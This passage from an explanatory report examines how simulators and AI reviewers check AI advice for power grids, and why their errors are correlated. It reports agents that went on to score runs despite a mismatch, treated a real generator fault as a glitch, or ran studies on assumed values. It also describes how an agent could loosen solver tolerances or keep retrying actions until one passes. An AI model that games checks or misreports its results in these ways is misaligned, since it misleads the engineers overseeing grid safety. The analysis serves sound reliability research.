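It is harder to establish how many of these effects the Spanish studies included. EPRI, an American research institute, found that the reports it reviewed don't give the network layout or generation that planners studied the day before, or identify the control room's decision tools. EPRI used the investigators' earlier factual report, not the final one. The evidence indicates that the grid had passed the operators' checks and that steady-state checks don't compute some parts of the collapse, but it doesn't show that any particular simulator made a wrong prediction.

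Two of these sources have an interest in the outcome. The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, which both own power plants, paid for EPRI's review. Red Eléctrica ran the grid, and its report puts much of the blame on the plants. They disagree most about the warning signs. Red Eléctrica writes that nothing at noon could have "remotely predicted" what followed. EPRI cites voltages in the emergency range that morning and a rise of about 20 kV in under two minutes six days earlier. That rise took parts of the southwest above 435 kV and disconnected some customers. It is hard to dismiss because it showed that voltages could rise quickly without any fault. But evidence that the grid was fragile was not enough to predict this collapse.

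Red Eléctrica also argues that the blackout went far beyond N-1, counting up to twelve successive contingencies. The count is correct, but most of the later trips followed from the voltage rise that earlier trips had worsened, so they were not independent failures. A simulator that includes the relays can compute such a chain from its first event, but a check that removes one component and leaves everything else connected misses the later trips.

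The investigators later used simulations too. Power Magazine reports that in these simulations larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia (the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. These results are informative but share a limitation with the 1996 study, because the simulations' builders knew what they had to reproduce. The builders also lacked some of the data. The final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026), says that plant owners could not supply fault records for some trips and that imprecise clocks left the order of some events uncertain.

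Albustami and Taha propose a check that computes the voltage at each relay during the short window that determines whether it trips. On four test networks and a 2,000-node network that imitates the Iberian mechanism, the check flagged every event that caused a further trip within that window and never declared a plant safe that then tripped within it. They compared it with a more detailed simulator, not with the Spanish grid, so how well it works on real events is unknown. If the data on a relay are too poor to support a conclusion, the check reports that instead of a pass, which would be useful in any check on an AI model's advice.

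### Tests in which the simulator checks itself

These blackouts showed what the simulator had left out. Most experiments on AI advice don't compare the simulator with a real system. They are often matched-model tests like the one in OperAItor, where the same simulator checks the advice and stands in for the real system.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) ran such a test and then measured what happens when the match no longer holds. The TwinGridShield program checks each proposed grid action before release. It works on a standard 14-node test network and uses DC power flow, so it computes line flows but not voltages. It rejects an action that splits the network, overloads a line, takes a generator outside its limits or disconnects too much demand. The test used randomly generated proposals in place of an AI model's.

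With a matched simulator, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials, and TwinGridShield released none of them. TwinGridShield releases an action only if the simulator predicts that the resulting state will be within limits, and the experiment labels an action unsafe only if the same simulator predicts that it won't be. No action can meet both conditions, so barring a programming error, the number of unsafe releases would be zero even if the simulator got the physics wrong.

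Rafy says that finding zero unsafe releases confirms that the program follows its own rule, but doesn't show that the program is safe when the simulator is wrong. Engineers call this kind of check verification, and it is worth doing. The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76% for the rate of unsafe releases. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of trials, not for how well the simulator represents a real grid.

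In the second experiment, Rafy kept the checking simulator the same and changed the version that represented reality. In one series, the true demand at each node differed from the simulator's figure by a random amount, up or down. In the other, every line's true rating was lower than the rating on file.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted, demand wrong | Unsafe actions accepted, ratings too high on file |
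|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

These figures are the share of unsafe actions that pass, like the 5% in the earlier example, and not the false clearance rate. TwinGridShield rejected no safe actions in either series. If the same shares held for an AI model that gives unsafe advice 10% of the time, the false clearance rate would be about 0.6% with the 20% demand error and about 3.2% with the 20% rating error. Rafy left out trials in which the altered grid was already outside its limits before any action. This removed 159 of the 1,000 trials in the ratings series at the 20% level, so the table doesn't cover cases where the wrong ratings had already hidden an overload.

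The errors have the same nominal size, but the wrong ratings did about five times as much harm. The three-line example helps explain why. If the true rating is 128 MW, 20% below the 160 MW on file, the two remaining lines are certain to be overloaded at 150 MW each.

Now suppose the ratings are right but the city's demand is uncertain. An overload occurs if total demand exceeds 320 MW, 6.7% more than the simulator's 300 MW. If the city's demand is a single estimate that could be off by up to 20% in either direction, with every value equally likely, the chance of an overload is one in three. If the city instead consists of eleven equal districts, each with the same range of error but independent of the others, the errors partly cancel. The typical error in the total is then 20% / √(3 × 11), or about 3.5%, and the chance of an overload falls to about 3%.

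Scattered errors partly cancel in this way, and about half of what remains is on the harmless side. A rating error that affects every line in the same direction doesn't cancel, and it removes the same share of the margin everywhere. An action that uses 80% to 100% of a line's rating on file passes the simulator's check and then overloads the line. Demand errors that share a direction have the same effect. On an unexpectedly hot day, demand could exceed the forecast in every district at once, and the result would look like the right-hand column. If the true ratings were higher than those on file, the error would cause needless rejections but no false clearances.

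TwinGridShield's second experiment is much more informative than the first, but it tests only errors that Rafy thought of and could express by changing a number. The line ratings were also artificial, chosen so that the limits would matter. Since the simulator doesn't model voltages, no change to its numbers could have produced a failure like the Iberian one. A single-step DC calculation would give the same pass whether or not the relays were about to trip. Rafy lists voltage limits, dynamic behaviour and cascades among the study's omissions.

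### How tuning can hide the error

Tuning a simulator to fit past data, which Oreskes and colleagues criticised, can make it better, or it can conceal why the simulator disagreed with the measurements. Statisticians have a standard way to describe that disagreement. In *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan separated the error of a simulator from the noise in the measurements. In simplified form:

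y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is the measurement under conditions x, and η is the simulator's output with adjustable settings θ. The term δ is the model discrepancy, the systematic gap that remains even with the true settings because the simulator's equations are incomplete. The last term, ε, is measurement noise. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but not δ. The discrepancy also depends on x, so it can be small under some conditions and large under others.

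In a made-up grid, the voltage rises when plants that absorb reactive power disconnect. The simulator computes the rise in kV as θ times the absorption lost in Mvar. The true θ, based on cable and transformer data, is 0.04. But the simulator leaves out small solar systems, which also trip as the voltage rises and add another 0.0002 times the square of the absorption lost, in kV.

In the first recorded event, the grid loses 100 Mvar. The simulator computes a rise of 4 kV, but the real rise is 6 kV. The engineers don't know about the solar systems, so they change θ to 0.06, which makes the simulator match the recording exactly.

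| Absorption lost | Real rise | Original simulator (θ = 0.04) | Tuned simulator (θ = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Mvar | 2.5 kV | 2 kV | 3 kV |
| 100 Mvar | 6 kV | 4 kV | 6 kV |
| 200 Mvar | 16 kV | 8 kV | 12 kV |
| 300 Mvar | 30 kV | 12 kV | 18 kV |

Now an AI model recommends an action that could lead to the loss of 300 Mvar. The grid is at 410 kV, with a limit of 435 kV. The tuned simulator predicts 428 kV and passes the action, but the real voltage reaches 440 kV. The original simulator would also have passed it, by a wider margin, so tuning made the prediction more accurate. But tuning also removed the 2 kV mismatch, which was the only evidence that the simulator was missing something.

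The engineers can't tell from one event which explanation is right. They know only that 100θ + δ = 6, which holds if θ is 0.04 and the discrepancy δ is 2 kV, if θ is 0.05 and δ is 1 kV, or if θ is 0.06 and δ is zero. More events like the first one wouldn't help much. After a loss of 110 Mvar, the real rise would be 6.8 kV and the tuned simulator would give 6.6 kV, which many engineers would count as confirmation. They would need an event of a substantially different size, or a separate measurement of θ so that they couldn't adjust it to make up for the discrepancy.

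Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates the settings θ and the discrepancy δ together, with an uncertainty for both. If several combinations of θ and δ fit the data, the result still depends on what the engineers assumed beforehand about the likely values of θ and the likely shape of δ. An estimate of δ from past conditions is also of little use for predicting δ in conditions far outside them, and an AI model's proposal may take the grid into such conditions.

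The 1996 study includes both kinds of adjustment. Most of the changes Kosterev and colleagues made corrected how the simulator represented identifiable equipment. They knew, for instance, that the direct-current link had four terminals and that three hydro plants had been on automatic generation control. Each change also had its own visible effect. When they stopped the large steam turbines from responding in the simulation, the simulated frequency dip closely matched the recorded one.

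Customers' demand was different. After the other changes the simulated swings were still more damped than the real ones, and Kosterev and colleagues then altered the demand to improve the match. The new mix of motors and other loads was plausible for a Saturday in August, but they chose it with the recording in front of them. The final match was good:

| Stage of the event | Recorded damping | Simulated damping after the changes |
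|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | about 0% | 0% |
| After automatic generation control raised output | −2.66% | −2.62% |
| Shortly before the break-up | −7.62% | −6.35% |

It is much weaker evidence for the demand figures than for the rest, because other mixes of motors might have given similar damping. If the chosen mix was also making up for another missing effect, the simulator could be wrong on a winter evening, when few air conditioners or irrigation pumps are running. The region's utilities adopted the changes only on an interim basis in their studies of how much power the lines could carry, and Kosterev and colleagues call for further work on how demand behaves.

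## When do the simulator and the AI model make the same mistake?

In every false clearance, the AI model proposes an unsafe action and the simulator passes it. If these two errors were unrelated, they would seldom fall on the same case, and even a simulator with serious gaps would be a useful check. For example, a grid simulator that leaves out relay settings does no harm if the AI model never proposes an action that trips a relay. The danger is a shared error, where the AI model and the simulator are both wrong about the same case.

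### How errors come to be shared

The AI model and the simulator often use the same data, such as the file with the wrong line rating in the three-line example. Faulty live measurements can cause the same problem. Suppose the level gauge on a tank sticks at 60% while the tank keeps filling. The AI model reads 60% and advises opening the inlet further. The digital twin also starts from 60%, so it computes a safe level and passes the action, and the tank overflows.

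The simulator and the AI model may also use the same simplified physics. An AI model trained only on DC power flows learns nothing about voltages. A DC simulator like the one in TwinGridShield can't catch a voltage problem in the model's advice either.

An AI model can learn the simulator's errors if engineers train it on the simulator's output. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained a controller to switch lines and reconfigure substations on two test grids. The controller learns by trial and error in Grid2Op, a program that simulates grid operation, and a language model suggests better actions where the controller did badly. The power flow simulator checks each suggestion and keeps those that break its limits out of the training data. The final tests also run in Grid2Op, so if Grid2Op had a wrong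 line rating, the controller would learn to rely on it and the tests would count that as success.

Such training can make the advice safer while weakening the check. In the earlier Bayes example, 1,000 of 10,000 pieces of advice were unsafe, 200 of them because of something the simulator omitted. Suppose training on the simulator's verdicts replaces nine-tenths of the other 800 with safe advice. That leaves 280 unsafe pieces of advice, or 2.8%. The simulator still passes 196 of the 200 and about 4 of the remaining 80, so about 2.1% of the advice it passes is unsafe. Before the training, a pass reduced the risk from 10% to 2.6%. Now it reduces the risk only from 2.8% to 2.1%, because most of the remaining errors come from what the simulator omits.

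Two simulators can share errors too, even when different teams write them. A second simulator built by the conventions of 1996 would also have left out automatic generation control. Many tools share code. GridMind gets its power flows from pandapower, and a second tool that calls pandapower will repeat any bug in it. In smart homes, Zhan and colleagues found that a second simulator never disagreed with the first on any case that both covered.

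### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Shared data or code is an obvious source of shared mistakes, and engineers can avoid some of this sharing by having a second team build a simulator from scratch. Software engineers tried this approach decades ago and called it N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority's output. If each program fails in one case in a thousand and the failures are independent, any given pair of programs fails together in one case in a million.

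Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work but could use any reference books. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

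Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame both mistakes on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not on the specification. The shared faults also appeared at both universities, so having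 the same teacher doesn't explain them.

In two earlier experiments, the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever both versions produced it. That method can't detect an error that both versions make, and comparing two simulators has the same limitation.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and three of his former students strongly criticised the experiment. They said that its student programmers had worked casually on a small problem, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to UCLA's own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 found before acceptance.

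In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also explained that two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested this. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test it, on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

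The reply seems convincing on independence, although it comes from one side of the dispute. The critics have a point about scale, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they used. A second version can still be useful despite the result. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed in 0.004%, or about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed in about 0.0001% of cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work by Hatton in which the versions also weren't independent but could still make a system more reliable.

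### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately developed programs should be expected to fail on some of the same cases. Some cases are harder than others, and a case that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the rest.

Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on case x. Choose two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a particular case x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The cases also arrive at random, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all cases, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

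P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same case would be (E[θ])², the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

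The effect can be very large. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, so that each program has an even chance of failing on them, and each program fails on only 0.1% of the rest. In a million cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Cases | A given program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Easy | 990,000 | 990 | 1 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,990 | 2,501 |

Each program fails in about 0.6% of cases. If their failures were independent, we would expect 0.00599² × 1,000,000, or about 36 joint failures. The actual number is about 70 times that, because once one program has failed, there is an 83% chance that the case is a hard one, which raises the other program's chance of failing from 0.6% to 42%.

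For a grid simulator, a hard case might be a fault close to many solar plants, where the outcome depends on inverter settings that few people know. Two teams that work separately can still both get that case wrong.

An engineer can't use the formula to work out how much to trust a particular pair of simulators. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that nobody can estimate θ for a new project, because that would take many separately written versions. The formula also describes averages, and a given pair may do better or worse. The paper concludes that, in practice, people have to measure the dependence between versions and can't assume there is none.

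### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different methods. One team might use a different programming language, for instance, or a different kind of mathematics. Each method then has its own hard cases, θA(x) and θB(x), and the chance of a joint failure becomes

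P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance measures whether the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, when cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions, one from each method, can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A has the same 10,000 hard cases per million as before, and method B has 10,000 different ones. Each method still fails 5,990 times, but both fail together only about 11 times, compared with 36 if their failures were independent. If the methods share half of their hard cases, joint failures rise to about 1,256. In this example, they must share fewer than 1% of their hard cases to fail together less often than independent methods would. That is a demanding condition, but even reducing the overlap from full to half cuts joint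 failures by about half.

Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied the theory to Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that experiment as rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. A second method also has to be reliable enough on its own, because if it is very different but fails often, a version from each method may fail together more often than two versions from the better method.

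Because an AI model and a simulator are so different, this formula suits them better than Eckhardt and Lee's. A language model may misread a request or confuse two substations, but these cases are easy for a power flow calculation, which doesn't depend on how the request was worded. So the covariance is probably low for ordinary mistakes, and simulation is a good check on them. The covariance is higher when both use the same database or when the AI model was trained on the simulator's output.

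### What a second simulator adds

The earlier Bayes example shows how much depends on the second simulator's errors. As before, 10% of the advice is unsafe, and the first simulator passes 98% of safe advice and 5% of the unsafe advice it can judge. Engineers now add a second simulator with the same pass rates and act on advice only if both simulators pass it.

If neither simulator omits anything and their errors are independent, about 8,644 of the 9,000 safe actions pass both (0.98² × 9,000), as do 2.5 of the 1,000 unsafe ones (0.05² × 1,000). An action that passes both then has about a 0.03% chance of being unsafe (2.5 / 8,646), down from 0.56% after one pass.

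Now suppose that both simulators omit the same fifth of the failures. Of those 200 unsafe actions, 192 pass both checks, since each simulator treats them as safe. Another 2 from the remaining 800 pass. So 194 of the 8,838 actions that pass both checks are unsafe, or about 2.2%, compared with 2.6% after one check. A third simulator with the same omission would hardly change the figure.

| The second simulator | Unsafe after one pass | Unsafe after two passes |
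|---|---|---|
| Nothing omitted by either, independent errors | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Exact copy of the first, a fifth omitted | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Separate errors, but the same fifth omitted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Includes half of what the first omits | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Includes everything the first omits | 2.6% | 0.14% |

The bottom row is optimistic because it assumes that the second simulator has no omissions of its own. Even so, the table suggests that a cruder simulator that includes relay settings may be more useful than a highly refined one that, like the first, omits them. Requiring advice to pass both simulators also raises the share of safe advice rejected from 2% to about 4%, if the simulators reject it independently.

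### When unanimity is uninformative or suspicious

Climate scientists have long faced this problem, because many groups run their own simulators of the atmosphere and oceans. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what follows if these simulators all make the same prediction. One argument is that at least one of them is probably right about the question, so a prediction they all share is probably true. Another, which uses the likelihood ratio again, is that they would be much more likely to agree on the prediction if it were true than if it were false. Parker concluded that neither argument worked for the climate simulators of the time, and that their agreement alone did not show that an interesting prediction was likely to be true or that scientists should become much more confident in it.

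Her conclusion is about what agreement adds, and a prediction can still be well supported by basic physics or observations. Grid engineers are also better placed than climate scientists to check whether two simulators make independent errors, because they can run both on recordings of many past disturbances and count how often both get the same one wrong. Engineers who have done this don't have to rely on abstract arguments about independence.

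Sometimes more agreement should lower confidence. Gunn and colleagues (2016) analysed this statistically in *Too good to be true*, using examples such as witnesses identifying a suspect. Witnesses make mistakes, so in a large group someone should pick the wrong person. If they all pick the same suspect, it becomes more plausible that something is wrong with the line-up.

The same can happen with checks on an AI model's advice. Suppose that 90% of the advice is safe, and that a noisy check passes 90% of safe advice and 30% of unsafe advice. Engineers repeat the check with independent errors. But there is also a 1% chance that the whole set-up is broken, perhaps because the limits failed to load, so that everything passes. After n passes in a row,

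P(unsafe) = 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01) / [0.1 × (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01) + 0.9 × (0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01)]

This falls to 0.22% after six passes and then starts to rise. It is 0.85% after 20 passes and 6.9% after 50, not far below the 10% before any check. A working set-up would almost certainly have rejected something by then, so the unbroken run of passes points to a fault in the set-up.

The effect depends on the checks being noisy. With the steadier simulator from the running example, which rejects only 2% of safe advice, the risk reaches its lowest point, 0.12%, after three passes and is still only 0.17% after 20. A deterministic simulator run 20 times on the same inputs must give the same result each time, so its unanimity isn't suspicious, but the repeat runs add no evidence.

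### A second AI model as reviewer

Engineers might instead ask another language model to review the simulator's output before anyone acts on it, much as OperAItor used one as a judge. This helps less the more often the reviewer is wrong on the same cases as the AI model that gave the advice or the simulator that passed it. Several research groups have measured how often language models share errors.

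*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a better model isn't necessarily a more independent reviewer. Models that graded less accurate models scored them too high, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct.

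Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Many of the sentence pairs were ones people disagree about, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so agreement might be more reliable on questions with a definite answer.

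But shared errors also occur on questions that have definite answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so measuring pairs can understate how often a whole panel fails. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, but the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

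The closest test to a reviewer approving a claim comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They measured how often two language models accept the same false claim, and wrote the probability as

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is Littlewood and Miller's formula with the covariance written as a correlation. When the researchers judged the models by their text answers, ρ was about 0.25.

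Suppose the simulator passes 5% of unsafe advice and the AI reviewer passes 10%. If their errors were independent, both would pass 0.5% of unsafe advice, so the reviewer would stop nine-tenths of what the simulator missed. With a correlation of 0.3, both would pass about 2.5%, and the reviewer would stop only half. The 0.3 is an assumption, since these studies measured pairs of language models, and the correlation between a language model and a simulator could be lower or higher.

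It could well be higher if the reviewer sees only the simulator's output. A language model can notice when the numbers in a report contradict each other, as one did in the GridMind run, but it can't find an omitted relay in a table of voltages that are all within limits. Using a model from another company doesn't solve this. Gorbett and colleagues also judged the models by their internal activity, using two kinds of simple classifier. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

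They also propose a test that needs no correct answers. An engineer could ask both AI models whether the voltage will stay at or below 435 kV and, in a separate question, whether it will go above 435 kV. If both models say yes to both questions, they have certainly made the same error. But two models would pass this test if they consistently gave the wrong answer or relied on the same faulty simulation. If the engineer gives the reviewing model the relay settings from the site or a recording of the last disturbance there, it might find an error that the simulator's output can't reveal.

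## What changes when the AI model runs the simulator itself?

In most of the systems described so far, engineers or fixed software prepared the simulation, and the AI model supplied only the action. Developers are now building agents in which a language model also picks the network file, writes the code that calls the simulator, chooses which failures to test, reruns simulations that go wrong and writes up the result.

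Letting the AI model run the simulator itself causes two problems. The AI model may simulate a case that differs from the real one, so the result applies to a different grid. And if the AI model can keep trying actions until one passes, it tends to end up with one that the simulator rates as safer than it is.

### How the simulated case can go wrong

In the three-line example, opening one line and then losing another puts 300 MW on the last line, which has a rating of 160 MW. A correct N-1 check therefore rejects the advice. Any one of these mistakes would turn the rejection into a pass:

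| Step | Mistake by the AI model | Highest load in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of network case | Loads a night-time case in which the city uses 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Units | Enters the demand as 0.3, in gigawatts, where the simulator expects megawatts | 0.3 MW |
| Equipment status | Includes a fourth line that is out for repair | 150 MW |
| Failures to test | Leaves out the loss of a second line | 150 MW |
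| Reading the output | Reads the results from before the second loss | 150 MW |

The simulator's arithmetic is right in every row. The choice of solver can also cause a mistake, for example if the AI model uses a DC power flow to check an action that threatens the city's voltage.

Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) recorded such mistakes in detail in *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow*. They had two agents, both running on the language model Grok 4.7, study a 133 MW battery and a 130 MW data centre on a 2,000-node imitation of the Texas grid. They found ten errors in the agents' logs and reports. The agents' own checks caught two, and the engineers' supervision caught six. An agent reported one itself, and the last came to light when an engineer reviewed a report.

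One error the agents caught was a data file in which two electrical properties of the network were swapped. Another discrepancy, not among the ten, occurred in the electromagnetic simulations of a weak connection point, where the battery supplied 130 MW although the study called for it to charge at 133 MW. The agent still scored the results of those runs.

The output was also easy to misread as evidence against the battery and data centre, because at least one generator fell out of step in all 44 simulations of the full grid. When the agent repeated 15 of the simulations without the battery and data centre, the same generators fell out of step in 13, so most of the trouble in those 15 cases came from the simulated grid, not the project. The other 29 simulations have no such comparison.

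An AI model may also fill in details that nobody gave it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), which is unrelated to Argonne's GridMind, describes an agent that assesses whether a new power station or large load can connect to a grid. An early version responded correctly to only 2 of 15 requests that omitted the location, size or type of the connection. A typical failure was to run the study with assumed values. Shamseldein then added a fixed rule that prompts the user for missing details before the language model handles the request, and the agent got all 15 right.

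When asked during development how much load a particular node could take, the language model DeepSeek-R1 didn't run the simulator. It answered about 127 MW, while the simulator's limit was 3.9 MW. The system now sends such questions straight to the simulator. This failure may be rare, because the same model used the simulator for all eight capacity questions in a later test with that safeguard off.

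### What convergence shows

A power flow solver takes the entered data, d, and adjusts the voltages, x, until the largest mismatch between the power entering and leaving any node, max |f(x, d)|, falls below a small tolerance. Convergence means that the voltages fit the data. If the data contain the wrong demand, the solver returns an accurate solution for that demand.

Failure to converge is just as easy to misinterpret. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it means the procedure found no solution within its stopping rules. The action may still be physically possible. By contrast, when an optimiser reports that a problem is infeasible, it means the stated constraints can't all hold at once, perhaps because one of them is wrong.

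To speed up its solver, the agent in the Texas study reused parts of earlier calculations. On a lightly loaded grid, this produced a voltage collapse that wasn't real, an error that might make a safe action fail the simulator's check. In another run, a quantity rose to 2.6 times its normal value. The agent treated this as a numerical glitch, but the engineers recognised a generator falling out of step. Dismissing a real fault like this might let an unsafe action pass.

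Rejecting an action because its simulation doesn't converge is less cautious when the grid is already in trouble and the action might relieve it. A bigger danger is that an AI model may change the problem until the solver converges, for example by loosening the tolerance or lowering the demand. Kemabonta and colleagues instructed their agents never to loosen a criterion or tolerance, and to stop and report when stuck.

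### Right numbers from the wrong analysis

Developers often test these agents on problems with known answers, but a wrong calculation can still produce the right answer. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its test set, PowerCodeBench, has 2,000 requests covering 39 grid networks. One such request is to add a generator and report the heaviest line loading. For each request, a language model writes a program that uses the pandapower solver. The program passes if it runs and prints the right number, to within about 1% for most quantities.

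Without help, 14 language models succeeded on 0% to 24% of the requests at the first attempt. Most failures were programs that didn't run, often because they called functions that don't exist. About half of the larger open models' programs that did run printed a wrong number. With selected pages of documentation and up to three rounds of repair, the six best open models and four commercial ones reached 52% to 69%. The commercial models were mid-tier, from early 2026, and had no access to tools, so the strongest current models would probably do much better.

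Engineers then examined programs that had printed the right number. They compared 170 pairs, each written by the same language model for the same request. One program in each pair came from simple repair using error messages, and the other from the full method with documentation. The analysis was wrong in 34.1% of the simple-repair programs and 12.4% of the full-method programs. In a broader sample from the full method, it was wrong in roughly one in five. Some programs used the wrong network or solver, left out a requested change, or read the wrong results table.

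A program that omits a requested change can still report a nearly correct number if the change has little effect on that number. Suppose the request is to add a generator and report the heaviest line loading. If the most heavily loaded line is far from the generator, a program that omits the generator may still be within 1% of the correct value, but it could be badly wrong about a line close by.

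Making the tolerance ten times stricter removed about 40% of the wrong analyses and fewer than 2% of the right ones. But this test needs a trusted answer to compare with, which an operator asking about tomorrow's grid doesn't have. Wu and colleagues also tried automatic checks that rerun the program and record what it does. These caught about 90% of the wrong analyses, but fewer than half of the programs they flagged were wrong. The checks are useful for deciding what an engineer should review first, but not for approving an analysis.

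*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success with an agent that uses a solver called ANDES. The agent retrieves relevant pages of the manual and gives the language model an exact list of the devices in the network, so the model doesn't have to guess their names. On 100 conversations of three requests each, the language model alone completed none, because its code never ran. A version with additional training completed 58, and the versions with retrieval completed all 100. A separate program applied the same changes in ANDES to get the expected answers, so the test checked whether the agent had set up the requested calculation, but not whether ANDES represents a real grid correctly.

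The conversations also used standard test networks. Rojas and colleagues, who describe a different system with the same name, randomly change the loads in such networks for their tests, because language models have probably seen the originals in training.

### Choosing which failures to test

An AI model can set up every simulation correctly and still miss a dangerous failure because it never simulates that failure. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods could find the most harmful pairs of simultaneous line or transformer outages (an N-2 study) on a standard 39-node network. The network has 46 such components, which gives 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, but each method could simulate only 80 of them before submitting the 20 it considered worst. A hidden program simulated all 1,035 pairs and compared the results with each submitted list, over eight versions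 of the network with different loads and generation.

| How the 80 pairs were chosen | Share of the 20 worst pairs found |
|---|---|
| Most heavily loaded components first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| A standard quick estimate of flows after an outage | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Components at the best-connected nodes first | 0% |

Every method in the table used the full 80 simulations, so the differences came entirely from which pairs each method chose. Qwen3.5 did no better than the quick estimate, apparently because it just tested the pairs that the estimate ranked highest. GPT-5.5's results varied a lot between versions of the network, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The worst pair it found was on average 96% as severe as the true worst, but it usually missed most of the other worst cases. Newer language models may choose better pairs.

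Another language model, Command-R, found 13% of the worst pairs, but only 2% were both simulated and included in its final list, mainly because it seldom submitted a list. An engineer who read only the submitted lists would have missed dangerous outages that the simulator had already found.

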